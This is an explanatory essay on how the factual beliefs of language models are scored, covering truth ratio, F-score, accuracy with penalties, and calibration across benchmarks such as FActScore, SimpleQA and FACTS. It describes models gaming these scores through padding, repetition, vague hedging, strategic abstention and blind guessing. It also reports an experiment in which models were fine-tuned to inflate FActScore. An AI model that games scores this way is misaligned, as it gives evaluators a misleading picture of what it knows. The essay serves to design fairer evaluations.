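# Scoring the Beliefs of Reasoning Systems: Gaming, Calibration and Honesty

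## Beliefs, reports and scores

Scoring a belief means comparing what a person or machine has stated with what turned out to be true, and expressing the match as a number. Teachers do this when they mark exams, and weather services do it when they check a season of rain forecasts against the rain that fell. Developers of artificial intelligence do it with language models, programs that first learn to predict the next word in large collections of text and are then trained further to answer questions. Philosophers also score beliefs, in a branch of the theory of knowledge that tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the aim of accuracy alone. In all these cases, a score that tracks knowledge fairly well may start to track something else once someone tries to raise it.

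### What the grader sees

Every scoring exercise involves a belief, a report and a ground truth. The belief is a state of the system that helps to explain what it says and does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai remembers that garden snails have both male and female organs, and says so. This belief is part of the reason for the remark. The report is what the system says to the grader, and it may differ from the belief. The ground truth is the set of answers or outcomes the grader checks the report against. The grader sees the report and the ground truth, but has to infer the belief or do without it.

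Whether language models believe anything in the human sense is disputed, but a working definition is enough to calculate scores. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when the question puts no pressure on it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked directly, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller in the south of France asks the way to the capital. If the answers conflict, the paper counts the model as having no belief on the point.

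The ground truth can also be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a paper on short factual questions, uses a grader that looks for an exact match with a list of accepted answers, so it marks a correct answer as a failure if the list lacks that wording. Strictly, then, a score measures agreement with an answer key. The theory of scoring mostly assumes that the key is correct.

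### Full beliefs and degrees of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* is organised around two forms of belief, qualitative and quantitative. In the qualitative form, called full belief, a system accepts a statement, rejects it or withholds judgment. In the quantitative form, it has a degree of belief, also called a credence, which is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

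A single full belief is easy to grade because it is either true or false, but a set of them is harder to grade. *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes*, Siscoe's survey of the philosophical work, starts from William James's advice to believe truth and shun error. These goals conflict, because someone who accepts every statement they are given will believe all the false ones as well as all the true ones, while someone who always withholds judgment will believe none of them. Any score for full beliefs therefore has to set the value of gaining a truth relative to avoiding an error.

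The Lockean thesis, a popular way to connect full belief with degrees of belief, holds that it is rational to believe a statement fully exactly when it is rational to have a degree of belief in it at or above some threshold. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, where one has won but the winner has not been announced, the rational degree of belief that any given ticket lost is 0.999. With a threshold of 0.9, a person should believe of each ticket that it lost, and should also believe that one of them won, but these beliefs cannot all be true. Some philosophers respond by raising the threshold to 1, but people could then rationally believe almost nothing. Siscoe reports that others, including Easwaran, Fitelson and Pettigrew, drop the demand that a large belief set be logically consistent. On their view, an error in a belief set is weak evidence of careless thinking, because a person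 can form all thousand beliefs that a ticket lost on excellent evidence and still know in advance that exactly one of them is false.

Degrees of belief raise a different problem because they are neither true nor false. If it rains, a degree of belief of 0.6 in rain was only closer to the truth than 0.5. One solution is to measure the distance between the number and the outcome. The best-known measures of this kind are proper scoring rules, under which a system expects its best score when it states the probability it believes. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) proposes looking instead at the all-or-nothing guesses that a degree of belief would license. A walker who is 75% confident that the way home is to the left, and 25% that it is to the right, should guess "left" if forced to choose, and that guess is either true or false.

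A forced guess may not express a full belief. Horowitz offers a choice between the statement that the moon is made of green cheese and the statement that the next seven cars to pass the window will all be green Toyotas. A sensible person picks the Toyotas while thinking that statement almost certainly false. This is not dishonest if everyone understands that the question asked for a best guess. But a grader who marks the answer right or wrong cannot tell whether it was a guess or something the person knew.

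### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions asked, with a refusal to answer counted as a failure. This is the usual sense on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models. (Philosophers apply the word more widely, to the closeness of a degree of belief to the truth, and Ren and colleagues apply it to the beliefs they elicit, before any pressure has changed the report.)

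A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% are true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains calibration with a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. The statistician Dawid's stricter requirement is that, for every probability *t*, rain fall on about a fraction *t* of the days on which the forecaster said *t*. A forecaster can meet the first requirement but not the second. Suppose it rains every second day, and a forecaster tosses a coin each morning and announces 90% for heads and 10% for tails. The average forecast would be 50%, which matches the share of rainy days, but rain would fall on only half of the "90%" days.

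A system is honest when it reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Ren and colleagues write *B* for the belief, *S* for the statement and *T* for the truth. Comparing *B* with *T* shows whether the system is right, and comparing *S* with *B* shows whether it is honest. They count a statement as a lie only if it conflicts with the system's belief and the system intends the hearer to accept it. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is therefore mistaken but not lying.

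Any one of these properties can occur without the other two. For example, several systems might each answer a hundred questions and give a probability for every answer.

- *Accuracy alone.* A system is 90% sure of each answer and gets ninety right, but states 60% every time in order to look modest. Its claims at 60% come true far too often for good calibration, and it does not believe the figure it gives.
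- *Calibration alone.* A system knows the answers to a hundred four-option questions, picks options at random anyway and states 25% for each. About twenty-five picks turn out right, so the stated figure fits the frequency, while the accuracy is dismal and the reports contradict what the system believes.
- *Honesty alone.* A system has absorbed popular misconceptions from its training text. It is 99% sure of each answer, says so, and gets forty right.

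### Abstention and hedging

Gaming means raising a score by changing what one reports without learning anything new. Its two main forms are abstention and hedging, though both also have honest uses.

Abstention, or declining to answer a question, reduces errors but also lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats this trade-off as the main thing an evaluation should assess. Answering "I don't know" is honest when a system has no idea, but it is gaming when the system has a decent answer and withholds it to protect its score. Scoring can also reward guessing over abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and a Model B that is similar except that it always guesses. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else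 earns none, Model B scores higher even though it has no more knowledge than Model A.

Hedging is weakening a report to lower the risk of error. A system can hedge by being vague, saying "sometime in autumn" where it might have said "September 30", an example from the same 2025 paper. It can also give several answers at once, such as "Yale or Harvard" instead of "Yale" when asked which law school an applicant will choose. Horowitz, discussing work by Dorst and Mandelkern, notes that the longer answer is more likely to be true but less informative. A system that has to state a number can hedge by moving it towards the middle.

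Forecasters sometimes use "hedging" more broadly. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, applies it to any forecast that spreads probability over more than one outcome. By that definition, anyone who says "70% chance of rain" is hedging. The narrower sense is more useful for scoring because it distinguishes a forecaster who believes 70% and says so from one who withholds information by saying 70% while believing 95%, even though a listener hears the same forecast from both.

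How much harm a gameable score does depends on what the score is for. The psychologist Yates distinguishes between using a score to summarise how well a finished collection of forecasts matched the outcomes and using it to reward the forecaster. In the first use, a gameable score may do little harm, provided the forecasters were not trying to improve it. Scores for language models are put to the second use. Kalai and colleagues point out that evaluations inform which models developers deploy, and that developers in effect optimise scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. A model that happens to report in a way that scores well is therefore more likely to be selected, even without any intent to game the score.

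In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more frequent. The reward often comes from a second program, a reward model, which developers fit to human judgments of which answers are better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, that reward models reproduce this preference, and that training then pushes the language model towards detailed fabrication. If the reward is badly chosen, training that should make a model more truthful can instead teach it to sound confident and fluent.

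### The test for a score, and ten questions

This suggests testing any score by asking which report would maximise its expected value, given what the system believes. If that report matches the belief, the system gains nothing by gaming the score. If it doesn't, selecting and training systems on the score will still tend to produce that report.

Expected value is the average result over many repetitions of the same gamble. To find it, multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products. For an answer that has probability *p* of being right,

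expected score = *p* × (score if right) + (1 − *p*) × (score if wrong).

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and *p* is 0.70. The expected score is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70, so a hundred such answers would earn about 70 points in total. The expected total for a test is the sum of the expected scores for its questions, even when the questions are related.

Suppose a system faces ten questions. For each question, the table gives the probability that the answer the system considers most likely is right.

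| Question | Probability of being right | Expected correct answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 4.34 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 4.94 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 5.44 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 5.84 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 6.04 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 6.14 |

If the system answers everything, its expected number of correct answers is 6.14. If the questions are independent, the count typically differs from that average by about 1.2 answers (the standard deviation), and the system gets all ten right roughly once in 900 sittings.

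The example assumes that the system's degrees of belief equal these probabilities. When it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time, so its beliefs are well calibrated even if its reports are not. The later questions must also be open-ended, because the likelier answer to a yes-or-no question always has a probability of at least 0.50. If the best answer has a probability of only 0.10, there must be at least ten possible answers, as there are for a stranger's birthday. The number of full beliefs the system holds depends on the Lockean threshold, since three answers reach 0.90 and seven reach 0.50.

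On question 10, the system can state its answer flatly, say that it does not know, name a season instead of a day, or give the date and add that it has a one in ten chance of being right. Its knowledge is the same in each case, so any difference in expected score between these replies comes from the reporting alone.

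## The share of stated beliefs that are true

The simplest score for a belief set is its truth ratio, the number of true stated beliefs divided by the total number stated. A system that states ten beliefs, seven of them true, has a truth ratio of 0.7. In machine learning, this is usually called precision. The ratio excludes questions the system declined to answer, so it shows how far to trust the system's claims, but not how much the system knows.

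### Reliability in the theory of knowledge

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, such as eyesight in good light, rather than an unreliable one, such as wishful thinking. According to Dunn's *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), philosophers broadly agree that when beliefs are all-or-nothing, a process's reliability is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. Alvin Goldman, the best-known reliabilist, applied the idea to single belief-forming processes in 1979 and to whole psychological systems in 1986. His 1986 version required the permitted processes to yield a share of true beliefs above some high threshold.

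The share of true beliefs depends on which beliefs are counted. Dunn imagines a professor who, each day, lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question and tells the truth to the others. Jane has always happened to be even-numbered, so everything she has learned from him is true. Her method is still unreliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier. Dunn therefore also counts the beliefs a process would have produced in slightly different circumstances. A benchmark can count only the answers a system actually gave, so its truth ratio is evidence of reliability in the philosophers' sense, and rather weak evidence if the questions are few or unusual.

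Degrees of belief are harder to score this way because they are neither true nor false, and so have no truth ratio. One natural substitute, which Goldman adopted in some of his work, is their average closeness to the truth. Dunn argues that this measures the wrong thing, using an example with three bird detectors. A blue-jay detector registers a blue patch in a tree and assigns 0.95 to there being a blue jay, and a blue jay is there 95% of the time. A cardinal detector registers a red patch and assigns 0.7 to there being a cardinal. Berries are red too, so a cardinal is there only 70% of the time. An underconfident blue-jay detector responds to the same blue patches as the first but assigns only 0.6.

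Suppose the score is the squared gap between the degree of belief and the outcome, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, so that lower scores are better. The blue-jay detector averages 0.0475, the timid detector 0.17 and the cardinal detector 0.21. The timid detector therefore beats the cardinal detector, even though the cardinal detector assigns the best number its cue allows and the timid detector ignores much of the information in its cue.

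Dunn concludes that reliability for degrees of belief is calibration. With full beliefs there was no need to choose between counting truths and matching frequencies, because a process that gets more truths also matches the frequencies better. Goldman rejected calibration in 1986. He objected that if 70% of the propositions on which a person has an opinion are true, the person could be perfectly calibrated by giving 0.7 to each. Dunn replies that such a match would usually be an accident and would disappear once nearby circumstances were counted.

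Someone who has an opinion on every statement and on its negation can give 0.5 to all of them and be perfectly calibrated whatever happens, because exactly half must be true. Dunn concedes that this person is perfectly reliable, and compares them with someone who fully believes only statements of the form "P or not P". A person who sees a tiger running towards them and concludes only that either a tiger is running towards them or it isn't has a serious problem other than unreliability.

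This person lacks something close to what Goldman called power, the capacity to produce true beliefs in answer to a high proportion of the questions one wants answered. The truth ratio measures reliability but not power. This omission is not a fault when the ratio is used to describe a process, but it is when an evaluator uses the ratio as the whole grade.

### Raising the ratio by saying less

Suppose a system has stated *n* beliefs with an expected truth ratio *r*, and is considering whether to state another that has probability *p* of being true. The new expected ratio would be (*nr* + *p*)/(*n* + 1), which is higher than *r* exactly when *p* is higher than *r*. Stating a belief that is less certain than the average therefore lowers the expected ratio, so the system gains by withholding it.

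In the ten-question example, answering everything gives an expected ratio of 6.14/10, or 0.614. The answers to questions 6 to 10 all have a lower probability than that, so the system should drop them. The remaining five average 0.868, and questions 4 and 5 are below that. Dropping those two raises the ratio to 0.947, which is above question 3's probability of 0.90. Repeating the process leaves only question 1, with an expected ratio of 0.99. The system has then withheld nine answers, five of which were more likely right than wrong, and its expected number of correct answers has fallen from 6.14 to 0.99.

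If a system states no beliefs, its score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. An evaluator could assign a score by convention, but the obvious choices work badly. If the score is set to 1 because there are no errors, saying nothing is a better strategy than giving any answer that might be wrong. If it is set to 0, a single safe answer raises the expected score from 0 to nearly 1.

William James's two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, explain why a convention is not enough. Errors lower the truth ratio, but further truths raise it only if the system has some errors, so one true belief out of one and a thousand out of a thousand both score 1. A score that serves both aims needs a second term, which could be the share of questions answered correctly, or separate points for right and wrong beliefs.

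Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that caring about accuracy does not settle how much weight each term should get. All teachers want correct answers, but they may welcome guessing in one course and discourage it when training doctors.

The missing term can change how real systems compare. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen language models on 2,104 factual questions without access to a search engine. It calls the truth ratio "attempted accuracy". GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, declined 67.6% of the questions and got 49.6% of its attempts right. This placed it seventh by truth ratio, just ahead of GPT-5.1 (48.7%) and Claude 4.1 Opus (47.4%). But it ranked second from last by the share of all questions answered correctly, with 16.0%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.1 and 33.2% for Claude 4.1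 Opus. These results don't suggest that anyone trained GPT-5 mini to raise its truth ratio, and declining often may be sensible for a model that knows little. But the truth ratio alone makes it look equal to much more knowledgeable models.

### Raising the ratio by saying more

In a quiz, the evaluator chooses the questions, but in an essay or a biography, the system chooses which claims to make and how many. It can therefore raise the share that are true by adding claims that are more likely to be true than its average claim.

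Suppose the system answers all ten questions in a short essay, with an expected ratio of 0.614. It could change the essay in several ways without knowing anything more:

- *Padding.* It adds ten trivial truths, such as that a person's birthday falls on a day of the year. The expected ratio becomes 16.14/20, or 0.807.
- *Repetition.* It restates its answer to question 1 ten times in different words. The ratio becomes 16.04/20, or 0.802.
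- *Splitting.* If the answer to question 1 is a date, it states the day, the month and the year as separate claims. Each is at least as likely to be right as the full date, so the ratio rises to at least 8.12/12, or 0.677. It would pay to split the answers the system is sure of and leave the doubtful ones whole.
- *Vagueness.* For question 10 it names a season instead of a day. If that raises the probability of being right from 0.10 to 0.60, the ratio becomes 6.64/10, or 0.664.

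Vagueness is the hardest of these to call an abuse. Dunn compares a process that concludes "this patient has a broken finger or a jammed finger" with one that concludes "this patient has a broken finger", and supposes each is right 90% of the time. He takes it as uncontroversial that they are equally reliable, although the more specific conclusion is harder to reach and more useful to a doctor.

These weaknesses became a practical problem when researchers began grading long texts by truth ratio. One well-known method, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), was tested on biographies written by language models. A language model breaks the text into short claims, a second step checks each one against Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by stating ten times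 that Biden is a human. This was worrying because other researchers had already started training models to score well on FActScore.

To see how far such training could go, Jiang and colleagues wrote a few sample biographies in two bad styles, one uninformative and one repetitive, and had a language model produce more of each. They then fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and GPT-2, to write in those styles when asked for an ordinary biography. The table gives the scores before and after they applied Core, their filter for sub-claims.

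| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

On plain FActScore, GPT-2 writing empty sentences easily outscored Mistral writing real biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know a fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another test, the authors took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported sub-claims, and appended sentences from the models trained on the bad styles. With enough of this filler, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

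Filler raises the score most when a system's real claims are often wrong, as expected from the rule that *p* must exceed *r*. On medical questions, where Mistral's ordinary answers already scored 83.4% on a similar measure, the uninformative style scored 83.6%.

Core filters sub-claims after a text has been split into them and before they are checked. It weights each sub-claim by how informative it is, then selects the set with the greatest total weight in which no sub-claim implies another. To set the weights, the evaluator supplies a list of near-certain background statements, such as that the subject of the biography exists, breathes and is famous. A sub-claim's weight is −log *P*, where *P* is its probability given those statements. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3. Core removes repetitions, because they imply each other, and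 anything that the background statements already imply.

The weights also limit how claims are split. Core keeps a claim whole whenever its probability is lower than the product of the probabilities of its two parts. This catches a system that states every alternative to make sure one of them is true. A text claiming that a coin landed heads, that it landed tails, and that it landed on both would score 50% if the evaluator counted heads and tails separately. Core keeps only the claim that it landed on both, which is false, so the text scores 0.

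It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to sub-claims from several methods of splitting up text, and FActScore changed by no more than two percent in all but one case, where it fell by almost four. Duplicates therefore seem to do little harm unless someone optimises for the score. Jiang and colleagues also warn that Core depends on the models used to judge whether one claim implies another, and that it may not stop every form of manipulation. A more basic limit is that the filtered score is still a truth ratio, so a biography of one informative and certainly true sentence would score 100%.

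### Adding recall

The usual remedy for omission is to combine precision with recall, the share of the available truths that the system stated. On a quiz, recall is the share of questions answered correctly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this combination in SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions with a single short answer each, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

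A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each question receives one grade, so a system gains nothing from padding, splitting or repetition. The grading rules also prevent it from gaining by giving several answers or a vague one, which leaves it to choose between answering and abstaining. For example, if the question asks which Dutch player scored in a football match, a response that names two players is incorrect even if one of them scored. If the answer key gives 120,000, "more than 50k" counts as not attempted.

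The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. For *c* correct answers, *A* attempts and *N* questions, precision is *c*/*A* and recall is *c*/*N*, so

F = 2 / (*A*/*c* + *N*/*c*) = 2*c*/(*N* + *A*).

One more attempt, with probability *p* of being right, adds 2*p* to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. The expected F-score becomes 2(*c* + *p*)/(*N* + *A* + 1), which is higher than the current F exactly when *p* is greater than F/2. The table applies this rule to the ten questions, which the system answers in order from most to least confident.

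| Answers given | Expected correct | Truth ratio | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 0.947 | 0.437 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 0.868 | 0.579 |
| 7 | 5.44 | 0.777 | 0.640 |
| 8 | 5.84 | 0.730 | 0.649 |
| 9 | 6.04 | 0.671 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 6.14 | 0.614 | 0.614 |

Giving only the single safe answer was best under the truth ratio, but it is the worst choice in the table under the F-score. After seven answers the F-score is 0.640, and question 8 is worth attempting because its probability of 0.40 is more than half that score. After eight answers, half the F-score is about 0.324, so question 9, with a probability of 0.20, is not worth attempting. The best strategy is to give eight answers, one of which is more likely wrong than right. The system also gets as much credit for stating that answer flatly as for stating one it is 99% sure of.

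Wei and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of this kind, which they credit to Adam Kalai: the F-score always rewards a guess that is at least 50% likely to be right. The threshold is half the system's F-score, so it can't exceed 50%, and for most systems it is far lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered 28.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and left 35.0% unanswered, for an F-score of 35.0%. Any guess with a better than 17.5% chance of being right would have raised that score on average. GPT-4o, which attempted almost every question, scored 38.4%. Claude would have overtaken it by guessing at every question it left unanswered and getting just over 27% of them right.

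Oddly, the confidence a system needs before it should answer a question depends on how well it does on the rest of the test. To maximize its F-score, a system with a score of 0.9 should withhold an answer it is 40% sure of, while a system with a score of 0.3 should give any answer it is more than 15% sure of. Weaker systems can therefore raise their scores with less likely guesses, although a wrong answer does a reader the same harm in either case.

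The F-score has nonetheless remained in use. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) kept it in *SimpleQA Verified*, which cut the benchmark to 1,000 cleaner questions. They mainly corrected the questions and the answer key. The original set contained, for example, 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so it tested one narrow kind of knowledge repeatedly. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% without any change to the model.

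They also found that when the grader scored the same evasive answer repeatedly, it sometimes counted the answer as an attempt and sometimes as an abstention. For example, when asked how many years a television character had worked in his department, one model answered that the series gives no exact number but makes clear that it was a very long time. The inconsistency affects the F-score because a wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator, while an abstention adds only 1.

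*Thomson* (2026), a report on a more recent model, still uses the F-score on this benchmark and describes abstention under it as "neither free nor fatal". The research organisation Epoch AI dropped the F-score. In its *SimpleQA Verified* evaluation, the prompt tells models that they are playing "a guessing game, not a test", and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing was already the best strategy under that score, so the instruction at least puts all models on the same footing.

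### Omission in longer answers

A long answer doesn't respond to a fixed number of questions, so it can't be scored by the fraction answered correctly. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduces a score called F1@K for such answers. Its grading program, SAFE, uses a language model to split a response into individual facts and check each one with Google searches. The evaluator chooses *K*, the number of supported facts a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of recall and the truth ratio, which is the share of the checked facts that are supported.

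Suppose *K* is 20. A response with ten facts, all supported, has a truth ratio of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1@K is 0.667. A response with thirty facts, twenty of them supported, has a truth ratio of 0.667 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is higher, at 0.8, despite its ten unsupported facts.

Until a response reaches *K* supported facts, the formula is the same as the SimpleQA F-score with *K* in place of *N*, so a further claim raises the expected score when its probability of being true exceeds half the current score. Beyond *K*, recall cannot rise, so the incentives are the same as under the plain truth ratio. Trivial truths also count towards *K*, so a biography with *K* statements such as "this person breathes" would score a perfect 1 unless a filter like Core removed them first. Jiang and colleagues found that scores from SAFE's method of splitting and checking claims were easy to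 inflate, with uninformative biographies raising the truth ratio from 61.7% to 84.8%. Adding recall deals with omission but makes filtering more important, because padding a short answer now raises both its truth ratio and its recall.

Cheng and colleagues handle omission differently in different parts of the FACTS benchmark. For short factual questions, they separately report the share of responses that the grader marks as not attempted. They call this the "hedging rate", though it mostly measures abstention. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and its newer GPT-5 answered 55.7%, but o3 had a hedging rate of 1.9% and GPT-5 had one of 13.3%. When GPT-5 did answer, it was right 64.3% of the time, against 58.2% for o3, and its F-score was also higher, at 59.7% against 57.6%. A reader who knows how harmful errors are can use these figures to choose between the models. However,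 the main ranking uses the share of all questions answered correctly, and Cheng and colleagues note that guessing is the best strategy under that measure.

For questions about images, where answers run longer, the benchmark sets two conditions instead of taking an average. Human annotators list the essential facts in advance, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them all and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. In one example, a model's description of a mural of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature appeared in white in the bottom corner of the painting, when the name was in black below it. Padding a response cannot help it pass, because extra details can only introduce contradictions.

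The results depend on how accurately an automated judge applies the conditions. Against human annotations, the judge scored 72.3 out of 100 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions (both are averages of F-scores), so small differences between models mean little. The two best models on these questions scored 46.9% and 46.1%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points either way.

The part of FACTS that tests answers based on a supplied document penalizes vague answers. A user might ask for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, and a model might reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges too. The report supports every word of that reply, so two language models also judge whether each response properly addresses the request. A response that fails counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is true. The score therefore depends on the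 judges' view of what the user needed as well as on the truth of the claims.

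## Accuracy, and penalties for wrong answers

Unlike the truth ratio, accuracy keeps declined questions in the denominator, so a system can't raise it by withholding doubtful answers. But declining a question lowers accuracy exactly as much as answering it wrongly, so the measure rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

An answer with probability *p* of being right adds *p* to the expected number of correct answers, while abstaining adds 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a guess always exists if a question has a finite list of plausible answers and the grader will accept at least one of them. Even if the system has no information about which one is right, its probabilities for them must add up to at least 1, so at least one is above 0. In an example from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 announcement, a model that has no information about a person's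 birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it says September 10, and no chance if it abstains.

On the ten questions, the best strategy under accuracy is to answer everything, which gives an expected 6.14 correct answers. Stopping after question 7 would give an expected 5.44 correct and 1.56 wrong. Answering the last three questions adds 0.70 correct answers and 2.30 wrong ones, and the wrong ones don't lower accuracy.

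This does little harm if every system guesses, because the system that knows more will usually still score higher. If some systems guess and others abstain, the comparison is misleading, because differences in accuracy then reflect both how much each system knows and how readily it guesses.

It is harder to show that accuracy scores have made models guess more. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, collects some evidence, including a study in which Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention on 20 datasets and found that training models to reason made it worse by 24% on average. Such training commonly rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for declining to answer, so the result fits the incentive argument. But the average covers only two pairs of models, and reasoning training also changes much else. Ravikumar also acknowledges that later training for honesty has improved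 abstention in released models.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined how four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, score the answer "I don't know". HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) each rank models on a single test. Of the ten tests used across the four leaderboards, nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

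The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that honestly admits ignorance may score lower than one that makes up an answer, because the instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations.

Ten tests are a small sample, and the authors chose them for their influence. The wider HELM collection contains hundreds, including some that accept "unknown" as an answer. In one, a model is asked which of two people seen running from a bombing, a Christian and a Muslim, planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But a model earns that point by recognising that the question has no answer, which is different from admitting that it doesn't know an answer that exists.

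Kalai and colleagues also compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The truth ratio and the last row of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Truth ratio | 21.1% | 43.5% |
| Correct minus wrong | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy is weak evidence that it knows more, because it attempted almost every question while GPT-5-mini attempted little more than a third. GPT-5-mini could have closed the gap by guessing at the questions it declined and getting just over 7% of them right. An earlier comparison in Kalai and colleagues' announcement showed the same pattern. o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini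 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly.

### Subtracting points for errors

The obvious repair is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*,

which is above 0 exactly when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the threshold *t*. If a wrong answer costs one point, for example, an answer is worth giving when it is more likely right than wrong. The table applies the rule to the ten questions.

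| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Questions worth answering | Expected points from those | Expected points from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 10 | 6.14 | 6.14 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 1 to 8 | 5.12 | 4.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 to 6 | 3.88 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 to 4 | 2.56 | −5.44 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1 and 2 | 1.40 | −28.60 |

With *L* = 1, on average 4.94 of the six answers are correct and 1.06 are wrong, a difference of 3.88. Question 7 has a probability of 0.50, so answering it neither gains nor loses points on average. The same is true of question 3 when *L* = 9.

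Some standardised exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. On a four-option question, deducting a third of a point gives a blind guess an average score of zero, since 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0. Other exams give partial credit for a blank, which Kalai and colleagues show is equivalent. If a blank earns *t* points and a wrong answer earns 0, answering raises the expected score when the probability *p* of being right exceeds *t*. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this scheme into one with penalties. A penalty of 3 points therefore creates the same incentive as 75% credit for a blank.

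Unlike under the F-score, the threshold is the same for every question, however well the system does on the others. Answering only question 1, which maximised the truth ratio, no longer gives the best result. With *L* = 3, its expected score is 0.96 points, compared with 2.56 for answering the first four questions.

A score with a penalty still shows little about how strongly a system believes its answers. With *L* = 3, the system in the example gives the same flat answer at 0.80 confidence as at 0.99, and it abstains at both 0.70 and 0.10. The penalty also catches overconfidence only when it makes the system answer questions it should have skipped. Suppose a system is 80% sure of a set of answers and only 60% of them are right. It expects to gain 0.20 points on each but loses 0.60 on average. If it were 99% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time, its overconfidence would not change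 its score, because it should have answered them anyway.

### The same rule in engineering and philosophy

Ravikumar credits the idea to C. K. Chow, as do Kalai and colleagues. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which Chow published in 1970, is about machines that sort patterns into classes. A machine that reads printed letters, for instance, can name a letter or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow's rule is to reject a pattern whenever its most likely class has a probability below a threshold, which depends on the penalties for errors and rejections.

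Ravikumar gives the general formula for the threshold as (*a* − *w*)/(*r* − *w*), where a right answer earns *r* points, a wrong one *w* and an abstention *a*. If a right answer earns more than an abstention and a wrong one doesn't, any two scoring schemes with the same threshold rank systems in the same order. An evaluator who adds up points for right, wrong and missing answers therefore only needs to choose the threshold.

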